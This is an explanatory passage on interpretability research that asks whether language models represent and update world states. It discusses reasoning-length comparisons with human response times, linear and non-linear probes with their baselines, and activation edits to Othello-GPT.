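*D* is near 0 if the prediction changes mostly in the first layers and near 1 if it changes mostly in the last. People read words with a high *D* more slowly than other words that were equally surprising under the model's final prediction. The effect was small. *D* improved predictions of reading time about a third as much as the model's uncertainty about the next word did, and the average gain across eight reading datasets was not reliably above zero (*p* = 0.37).

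If a model updates a state event by event within one forward pass, problems with more steps must use more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found no evidence of it. They erased the activations of single tokens at successive layers and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers for later steps mattered up to about the same layer as those for earlier steps. The layers that most affected the answer were also no deeper, on average, for questions that chained more facts together.

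These results are evidence against event-by-event updating on those problems, but weaker evidence against combining steps in parallel, which needs few extra layers. The problems were school mathematics and chains of facts, so the results may not apply to stories about changing objects.

The layer at which a model's prediction settles has one advantage over human response time as a measure. A person can decide to wait before pressing a button, but a forward pass includes no such decision, and ordinary training rewards the prediction regardless of the layer at which it settles. Pylyshyn's objection is therefore weak here.

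### The length of reasoning text

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers, so its total computation can grow with the problem. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared the length of this text with human response times on seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They counted tokens instead of timing the model (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between token counts and human response times for the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds.

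Part of such a correlation can come from the length of the problems, because longer problems take people longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. The study removed the effect of length before comparing people with models, and a clear relation remained for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

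Hu and Wang summarize other criticisms of de Varda's result. One group pointed out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and suggested that the models had learned to be verbose. Another critic compared the inference to concluding that a bird and a car work alike because they perform similarly. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim a match in how much effort problems take, not in the algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also warns that its own kind of evidence does not establish a shared algorithm.

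Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. The correlation with human times hardly changed, which they take as a sign that training had fixed how the models distribute their effort. But the settings also barely changed the length of the text, and didn't change it at all on arithmetic, so a stable correlation is unsurprising.

The comparison of arithmetic problems is more informative. People took longer over sums in numerals when they had to carry a digit, but not reliably longer when the same kind of sum was written in words. The larger model also wrote more when it had to carry in numerals, and the two models together showed no reliable effect for sums in words. General verbosity doesn't predict this pattern. An extra written step for the carry would explain it, in which case the length reflects the model's procedure, but this doesn't show that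 people and models carry digits in the same way.

Pylyshyn's objection applies fully to reasoning text. Language models learn from texts in which people write more about harder problems, so a model could imitate this pattern without doing the extra thinking. Hu and Wang report one finding that suggests imitation is not the whole explanation. When smaller models learned by copying the reasoning text of models trained with rewards for correct answers, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, even though the smaller models still wrote long reasoning.

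### Varying only the simulated distance

Shepard and Metzler varied an angle and kept the task otherwise the same, while the reasoning studies compare problems that differ in difficulty for many reasons. A closer counterpart would change only the distance. Suppose twelve boxes stand in a ring and a marker starts on Box 1. It lands on Box 6 after either 29 or 113 clockwise moves. A model that follows the marker from box to box should write about four times as much for 113 moves as for 29, while one that divides by twelve and keeps the remainder should write about the same amount for both.

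A model might still write more about 113 moves simply because it has learned to write more about long journeys. One control, modeled on Pylyshyn's compass question, is to keep the story but ask whether the marker made an odd number of moves. The model can answer that without tracking the marker's position, so if its text grows just as much with the number of moves, its length is not evidence of simulation. If the text grows only when the question is where the marker ends up, the model is probably writing out the positions, and researchers would still need to test whether its answer depends on them.

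## Probing: reading the state from a model's activations

A model's answers and the length of its reasoning text are only indirect evidence of what it represents. With probing, researchers look for the state in the model's activations. They record the activations while the model processes a story, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the story from them, such as where an apple is. If the probe can locate the apple in stories it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain enough information to work out its location.

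### A probe experiment, step by step

Suppose we want to find out whether a model represents the apple's location in the box stories. We write several thousand stories in which the apple ends up in different boxes, and run each one through the model. We save one layer's vector for a token at a fixed point, such as the full stop after the last event, and record the correct box. We train the probe on most of these pairs, leaving the model unchanged, and use the rest to test whether the probe works on new stories. We normally repeat this for every layer, because a fact may be readable at only some of them.

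The usual choice is a linear probe. If *h* is the saved vector, the probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* is a grid of weights with one row per box, and *b* holds one extra number per box. Each row multiplies the numbers in *h* by its weights and adds up the results, which gives that box a score. The softmax function turns the seven scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *A* and *b* so that the correct box tends to get the highest probability. With seven boxes and vectors of 4,096 numbers, there are 28,679 numbers to adjust.

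The probe has to be simple, or it could work out the state itself. Suppose a coin starts heads up and somebody may turn it over at each of two moments. The activations hold only a 1 or a 0 for each moment, showing whether the coin was turned. The coin shows tails when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. No weighted sum of the numbers separates those cases from the others, so a linear probe would fail. A probe with a hidden layer, meaning an extra step of calculation between the activations and the probe's output, could learn to combine them. If a linear probe succeeds, the model has probably combined the two turns already.

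A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. Researchers usually compare a probe with always giving the most common answer, and with the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. For the box stories, we should also compare it with rules that need no tracking, such as assuming that the apple never moved.

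### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to continue two kinds of text. In the Alchemy texts, people give instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. The TextWorld texts are transcripts of computer-generated adventure games with doors, keys and chests. The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict whether statements about the final state, such as "the chest is open", were true.

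In the part of these models that processes the input, later words can affect the vectors of earlier ones. The researchers could therefore look for a beaker's final contents in the vectors of the words describing its initial contents. The probes did best on the colour word for that beaker. They barely beat guessing the most common contents when applied to words about other beakers.

| Basis of the prediction | Beakers: whole state right | Beakers: single beakers right | Adventures: whole state right | Adventures: single objects or pairs right |
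|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a network trained only on these texts | 1.5% | 62.8% | 14.4% | 81.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Assuming nothing changed | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Commonest final state | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

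The scores for single beakers look much less impressive next to the baselines. T5's 75.5 per cent is only about 13 points above the score from assuming that nothing changed, which fits Kim and Schuster's criticism that most of the accuracy came from trivial cases. The whole-state scores are low but harder to dismiss, because assuming that nothing changed never gets all the beakers right. But a whole state is easiest to get right after a single instruction, so an average over texts of different lengths can't show that the representation stays accurate through a long series of events.

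Another weakness of the adventure results is that T5's whole-state score fell only from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent when the researchers read facts about one object from the activations for words describing a different one. The model may spread the state over the whole text, or many facts may be easy to guess because the games share a room layout. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence tentative and the representation approximate, even considering an experiment in which Li, Nye and Andreas altered the activations.

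### Programs that steer a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for states that the training text never showed. They trained a transformer from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the text gave five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, but none in between. Given five new pairs, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4 per cent of the time.

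As the model wrote each program, the researchers recorded the activations it used to choose each operation. They trained probes to read three facts about the state that the operation would produce: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Linear probes scored 63.2 per cent (the geometric mean over the three facts), probes with one hidden layer 79.1, and probes with two 82.3. The probes did slightly better on the state just before the operation, scoring 85.6 per cent with two hidden layers.

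In the second half of training, the probe scores rose closely with the share of correct programs. This fits the idea that the model needs the states to write good programs, though training could have improved both independently. Earlier scores were misleading. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote a program that told the robot to pick up a marker nine times, whatever the grids showed. The robot never moved, so the probe had almost nothing to track.

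### Conversations with one detail changed

*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests whether models keep an up-to-date representation of a conversation. It makes seven kinds of small changes to dialogues between two people. For example, when one speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, the reply "he didn't" becomes "he did". The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the conversation, and gets credit only if it is right about the original and every altered version.

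The best of ten models got this credit on 49 per cent of the 500 conversations in the hand-made set. The models included GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, so the score doesn't measure current systems. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of the conversations are brittle. But the scoring is strict, and one of the two best models, Phi-3.5-mini, got 79 per cent of the original conversations and 74 per cent of the altered ones right. Some failures also seem to come from a tendency to give the same answer to most questions. Llama 3.2 1B was right 96 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "no", but only 11 per cent of the time when it was "yes".

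The study uses "probing" to mean asking the model questions after successive parts of a conversation, not training classifiers on its activations. It did examine the network in other ways, including switching off one component of a layer at a time. In Phi-3.5-mini, doing this in any of seven layers raised accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that those layers contained misleading signals or shortcuts. That may be right, but the model also favoured one of the two answers, and switching off a component could have raised accuracy just by reducing that bias.

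A trained probe could help explain the wrong answers. If a model wrongly denies that there are oranges in the garage, its activations might represent the wrong location for the oranges, or they might represent the right one without the model using it. The answer alone doesn't show which is the case.

### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The model never encountered these assignments, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which tag goes with each word.

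A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high score on real parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on random tags to 80.6 per cent but barely changed the score on the real task.

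*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents this check as a safeguard for probes. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a pure memorizer does best on the random task, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags ensure that the activations can't help the probe. The check is also hard to apply to states. It suits properties of individual words, as Belinkov notes, but the apple's location after four swaps is not a property of the word "apple".

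Jin and Rinard designed a control for the possibility that the activations contain only the starting grid and a list of the operations so far, and that the probe itself works out where the robot is. If so, a new probe should learn to interpret the same list under different rules about equally well. To test this, they kept the model's programs and activations but changed what the operations meant. They then calculated the states the robot would reach under the new rules and trained new probes to read those states from the same activations.

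| Probe | Original rules | Left and right exchanged | Every operation reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in every case, so the activations seem to fit the original rules better, though it is difficult to judge how much better. The reassigned rules produce larger drops, but they are also harder to follow. Under the original rules, picking up or putting down a marker changes none of the three facts, while under the reassigned rules those operations turn the robot. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, but a probe can often get the exchanged state by mirroring the original one, so the small drops in that column may understate what the model represents. A probe with two hidden layers can learn rules the model never used and still score 76 per cent,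 so its 82 per cent would be weak evidence without the comparison.

Researchers can sometimes read the state without a probe. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a transformer trained on 200,000 chess games, in which some moves included a letter for the piece being moved. Given a new game followed by the letter N, the model outputs a square predicted to hold a knight. In games at least 51 moves long, its predictions were correct almost every time, even for pieces other than the one that moved next. The method uses no separate classifier that could have done the tracking itself. But it requires specially prepared training text, and because it tests only the model's output, it doesn't show where the network stores the information.

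### When the text already holds the answer

A probe may also find the state because the input contains it in a simple form. If the apple never moves, the opening sentence names its box, and a network that merely passes its input along will let a probe find it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe can read the same description straight from the input. If *x* is the input, *f*₁ the part of the network that produces the activations and *g* the probe, there must be no equally simple function *h* for which

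*h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*))

Counts of which words occur near one another form a rough linear model of many facts, including which city is the capital of which country. A network that receives these counts may therefore seem to have learned geography when it has only kept what was already in its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work would be needed to show that the geography found inside language models is learned in their sense.

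Their other example is an abstract system that changes by a fixed rule, while the network receives only one measurement of it at each moment. A swinging pendulum is a simple illustration. Its state consists of its angle and its speed, but suppose the network receives only a series of angles. The difference between two successive angles gives the approximate speed, and a linear probe can subtract, so the probe may be able to read speed from the activations even if the network has not discovered it. More generally, 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct a state with *n* dimensions, according to a theorem Floris Takens published around 1980.

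One check is to train the same kind of probe on the input. This comparison can be unfair if the input has far fewer numbers than the activations, because the probe then has fewer weights to adjust. It is fairer to train the probe on the activations of an untrained network, which are the same size as the trained model's but don't reflect any learning.

Such comparisons can still mislead if they use only accuracy. Hewitt and Liang tried their linear probe on a version of ELMo whose layers for processing context had random weights. The probe scored 96.3 per cent on parts of speech, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 per cent for the two trained layers, so training seemed to add almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the random layers and 31.4 for the second trained layer. The probe on the random layers apparently relied more on recognizing individual words. Box stories with events whose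 order matters, such as swaps, would help because recognizing words would not be enough.

### When the training task forces the state to be there

If researchers train a network to list the contents of every box, it's no surprise that a probe can find the contents in its last layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. If *z* stands for the activations and *f*₂ for the rest of the network, there must be no simple function *h* for which

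*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*)

Here, "emergent" describes information that a model represents even though its training task doesn't directly ask for it, rather than an ability that appears suddenly during training. For example, researchers in 2017 trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit in it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. A prediction of one character doesn't generally reveal that. If the task had been to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the same finding would have been trivial.

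The condition also affects where to probe a language model. When a box story ends by asking what Box 1 contains, the model has to name the contents next, so we'd expect to find them in the last token's activations. Finding them after the third event would be more informative, because the model only has to predict the start of another sentence there. Jin and Rinard's robot largely meets the condition too, since an instruction to turn left doesn't reveal where the robot is standing.

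A world model can meet both conditions and still be narrow. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the representations in the beaker and adventure experiments "local", because there was no evidence that they explained anything about the models' behaviour on other texts.

### Whether the model uses the state

Even a probe that passes all these checks can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Later layers might compute the output from activations other than the ones that encode the state. Belinkov describes a study in which researchers trained models on data where a grammatical property never varied, so the property was useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

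Finding out whether a model uses a state requires an intervention. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg address this with a further condition, that the world model be "causal". Researchers who read the board state from the activations of a network trained on Othello then edited those activations to change it.

A failed probe is not decisive either, because the state may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to read, or at tokens and layers that nobody examined. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) notes that a probe also depends on the internal details of one model, so its results may not carry over to others. That paper tests chess models by their outputs instead.

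### Probing after every event

A probe at the end of a story also can't show how the model arrived at the state. The model could update the state event by event, combine events in parallel, or retrieve the contents of Box 1 only at the end, and the last token's activations could contain the same answer in each case.

Probing for the intermediate states is more informative. In a box story with nine events, researchers would use the probe to read the contents of all seven boxes after each event, before the question names a box. They would check the probe on objects that have moved, since the opening sentence already states where the others are. The probe should do well if the model maintains a running state, and badly if the model works out the contents only when the question arrives.

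Jin and Rinard's experiment comes close to this design, because they probed at every operation for states absent from the text. But their model could have recomputed each state from the starting grid and the operations so far. They also averaged the activations over all layers, which removes any sign of which state the network computed first. Researchers could train a separate probe on each layer to check whether the state after the fourth event becomes readable at a later layer than the state after the third. Strict simulation within a single forward pass predicts this delay. Parallel combination predicts much smaller delays and need not produce every intermediate state.

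Their network was also small and trained only on robot programs. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier research into how networks handle state changes internally had used only toy models. Work on general language models had instead examined how those models link objects to fixed properties.

A model's mistakes could be especially useful in a per-event design. Suppose a probe indicates after the third event that the model represents the apple as being in Box 2, when it is in Box 3. The fourth event then empties Box 2 into Box 5. A model that updates its own state should then represent the apple as being in Box 5, but there is no particular reason to expect this from a model that works out each state from the whole text. The probe might have misread the activations after the third event. Researchers could avoid that uncertainty by changing the activations so that the model represents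 the apple as being in the wrong box.

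## Interventions: changing the represented state and watching the answer

An intervention changes a model's activations during a forward pass to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose a probe indicates that the model represents the apple as being in Box 2. If the model uses this representation to answer questions, changing it to represent Box 5 should change the answer to Box 5, even though the text stays the same. If the model gets its answer some other way, the edit should make no difference.

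Scrambling enough activations will change almost any model's answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence unless it is the right answer for the altered state. Researchers therefore choose the altered state first, work out which answers would fit it, and compare those with the model's output with and without the edit.

### Two ways to change a state

A linear probe has a row of weights for each box, and each row is also a direction in the space of activations. Moving the vector *x* in the direction for Box 5 raises the probe's score for Box 5. If *d* is that direction and α sets the size of the edit, the new vector is

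*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

If α is too small, the edit has no effect, and if α is too large, the edit produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. A probe with a hidden layer has no single direction for each box, so researchers instead calculate how each number in *x* affects the probe's reading and adjust the numbers in small steps until the reading matches the new state.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, without needing a probe. Suppose that in one story the apple starts in Box 2, and somebody then empties Box 2 into Box 5 and Box 3 into Box 6. In a second story the apple starts in Box 3, and somebody then empties Box 2 into Box 4 and Box 3 into Box 1. The correct answers are Box 5 for the first story and Box 1 for the second. Researchers run the model on both stories and copy into the first run only the activations from the second that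 they think hold the apple's starting place. If the model applies the first story's events to the copied starting place, it should answer Box 6, which is wrong for both stories as written. An answer of Box 1 would suggest that the researchers had copied the second story's answer instead of its starting place.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. The model might not use the edited activations, or it might hold the same information elsewhere. For example, later tokens can still draw on the unedited activations for the words "Box 2".

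### Causal and causally complete world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give two conditions for a world model that a network uses. As before, *z* stands for the activations at some point in the network, *g* for a simple probe and *f*₂ for the rest of the network. The world model is causally complete if the probe's reading alone determines the output, meaning that there is a function φ₂ for which

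*f*₂(*z*) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

This condition is very strict. In a story about boxes, the contents of the boxes would have to determine the probability of every possible next token, including choices of wording unrelated to the boxes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think such a model may exist in networks trained on small artificial tasks, but doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT.

Their weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output. If *h* picks out that aspect, such as which box the model names, the world model is causal if

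*h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

The aspect must also vary from one input to another. Their example is the network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote unfavourable reviews when researchers held that unit at zero and favourable ones when they held it at one. The unit affected the tone but didn't determine each character.

Checking these equations only on ordinary inputs does little to show whether a model uses the state it represents. A model could answer every question about the boxes correctly while a probe reads the correct contents from activations the model never uses. The decoded contents would still predict every answer, because both are correct. To test this, researchers have to edit the represented state so that it disagrees with the text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing such equations on activations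 that no input would produce.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each new disc in Othello must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The lists give only the squares where players put new discs and leave out the colour changes, so the network never receives the state of the board.

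Othello-GPT has eight layers and represents each move with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. The researchers trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

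To test for memorization, "Emergent World Representations" trained another network on Othello games that never began with C5. This excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was 0.02 per cent, so it couldn't have been relying on memorized complete games.

Their probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes on the random-game network were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe that could only distinguish empty squares from occupied ones would do about as well, because about 53 per cent of squares were empty and guessing the colour of the rest would give an error of about 23 per cent. The error of probes with a hidden layer fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network, and the researchers concluded that the board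 representation was essentially non-linear.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels used. They trained linear probes on the random-game network to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75 per cent in their tests.

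The new labels suit the task because the same rule then gives the legal moves for either player. They also explain why the first linear probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Working out its colour therefore takes an exclusive-or (XOR) of the label and the turn, which no weighted sum can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can, so the 2022 probes were probably doing a little of the computation themselves.

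### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used the board it represented by changing one disc at a time in that representation. They edited the activations at the latest move until their non-linear probe decoded the new colour, then let the network predict the next move. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, they changed the disc on C4, but at the next layer the probe decoded its original colour again, presumably because that layer drew on information from earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, and the change persisted.

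Li and colleagues tested 1,000 Othello boards that legal play could produce and 1,000 that it could not. If an edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's nine most probable moves, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues used the same measure, but edited the network by adding a linear probe's direction at each layer. They also tested erasing discs, which never happens in a real game.

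| Edit | Method | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible boards | Small steps using a non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible boards | Small steps using a non-linear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Adding a linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
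| Change a disc's colour, second half of the game | Adding a linear direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Every illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94 per cent of the edited boards produced none. The figures without an edit show that changing one disc typically replaces only one or two of the legal moves. A network that ignored the edit would still get most of its list right, and the edits corrected nearly all the remaining errors.

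The impossible boards are especially informative because none appeared in the training data, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them. Its predictions still changed to the moves the rules would allow on those boards.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered for a particular move. They changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. For the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal, such as those holding the discs it would trap. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves and not just legal ones.

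### Seven more language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99 per cent accuracy in what Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding, and they learned very similar features of the board.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the board. It does make it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to one small network. But models can have similar representations without representing the state of the board. For instance, they might all have learned which squares are neighbours because that helps predict moves. Comparing representations also doesn't show whether a model uses them, so the evidence that it does still comes mainly from the edits to Othello-GPT.

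### A state that is used may not be updated

The edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. To do this, it has to apply some of the rules, since a move is legal only if the new disc traps others. But the edits don't test the transition rule, which determines how a move changes the board, because each trial ended before the chosen move could change anything. A network that worked out each board from the full list of moves, without using the previous board, could give the same results.

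To test whether the network updates the board it represents, researchers would need to supply another move after the edit. They could change one disc's colour after move 20 and then supply a move that traps a row of discs only if that disc has its new colour. If the network updates the board, a probe should find that the whole row has changed colour. If it works from the list of moves, the row should be as it would have been without the edit. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they inserted an intersection's pattern into the taxi model and then supplied a turn.

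Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents which discs the latest move flipped, which is most of the difference between the old board and the new one. When they removed this information for one disc, the network's predictions largely changed to fit a board where that disc hadn't flipped. Measured against that altered board, average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. We'd expect this if the network used the flips to compute the new board, but the experiment doesn't show where the rest of the board came from. Finding that out requires examining the network's components.

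The network may also use something other than the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the complete board right, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, so the network seems to combine the board with some shortcuts. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that a model relies only on the representation that was edited.

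### Mappings that can match any algorithm

Researchers often want to test for a whole algorithm rather than a single fact about the state. They write down the algorithm and its intermediate variables, then look for a mapping that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, with some coordinates assigned to each variable. Next they replace one variable's coordinates with those from a run on another input, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. If the output usually matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

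Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some mapping will match the two. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some set of activations. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, calculate any variable in the algorithm, and then set new activations that produce the required answer. The match can therefore come from the mapping's computation instead of the network's, which is also a problem with overly powerful probes.

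This also happens in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. With a complicated non-linear mapping, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

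Sutter and colleagues agree that researchers normally allow only linear mappings, to which their theorem doesn't apply. In their experiments on a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. They also point out that the theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, by a construction that amounts to extreme overfitting, and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. This second point is a weaker defence of interventions, because they measured their 100 per cent on examples that they hadn't used to fit the mapping.

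Linear mappings also have a drawback: they could miss things that a network represents non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some things this way. They call the choice of mapping a dilemma, since nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Their finding that simpler mappings become sufficient as training proceeds may help guide that choice. A simple mapping that works on a trained model but not on an untrained one is better evidence than any single accuracy score.

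The Othello edits are fairly strong evidence here. Nanda and colleagues used linear directions rather than non-linear mappings. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did use non-linear probes in 2022, but they trained them to read the board, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their mappings directly on the outputs the algorithm was supposed to give. The moves after an Othello edit were therefore an independent test, except that Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose some details, such as which layers to edit, because they gave the best results.

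### Several explanations of one small network

More than one explanation may pass the same strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check the possibilities by brute force, with two hidden layers of three units each. The network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

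The researchers first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. For each part, they listed the ways of interpreting its units as logical steps, such as AND or OR, that fit the activations. These averaged about 536 per part, for a total of more than 45,000. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect accuracy. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm, so by the usual standard the same network implemented both.

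Increasing each network's hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four functions didn't reduce it further.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful, so two explanations are both acceptable if each predicts a network's behaviour and allows researchers to control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. This reply is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a model's mistakes. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model simulates the boxes or retrieves the answer, because an explanation can be useful without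 showing which of the two the model does.

Another reply is that language models are very different from a network with six hidden units. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, which leaves few observations that can distinguish between the explanations. A box story has many objects, and researchers can edit each one and check several predictions. Results for networks trained on several functions partly support this reply, but results for larger networks count against it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

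### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one number in the activations tracks the apple's box but has no effect on the answer. A second number would affect the answer if it changed, but it hardly varies on ordinary stories. An edit that changes both will change the probe's reading through the first number and the answer through the second. The result will look as if the model uses its representation of the apple, when the two effects are unrelated.

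Méloux and colleagues describe a recent dispute over this problem. Makelov and others warned that interventions can activate such "dormant pathways" and give a false picture of how a model works. Wu and others replied, among other things, that such explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. As with the XOR network, this reply shows that the explanations are useful more than that they are true.

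An edit can leave the model with an unusual combination of activations. This is hard to avoid entirely, since the edit is meant to make the represented state conflict with the text in a way that wouldn't otherwise occur. Activation patching reduces the problem by copying values that the model computed for a real input, though these may still combine with the other activations in unusual ways. Researchers can also check that edited vectors are about as long as ordinary ones, and that edits of the same size in random directions don't have the same effect.

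The edits to Othello-GPT are unlikely to have worked by accident, because their results were so precise. An edit that merely disturbed the network would probably produce illegal moves. These edits produced almost exactly the legal moves for whichever board the researchers had chosen, including boards that can't occur in a game. A dormant pathway could do this only if it also followed the rules of Othello, and training would be unlikely to create such a pathway if the network didn't use it.

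## Reverse engineering: which procedure computes the state

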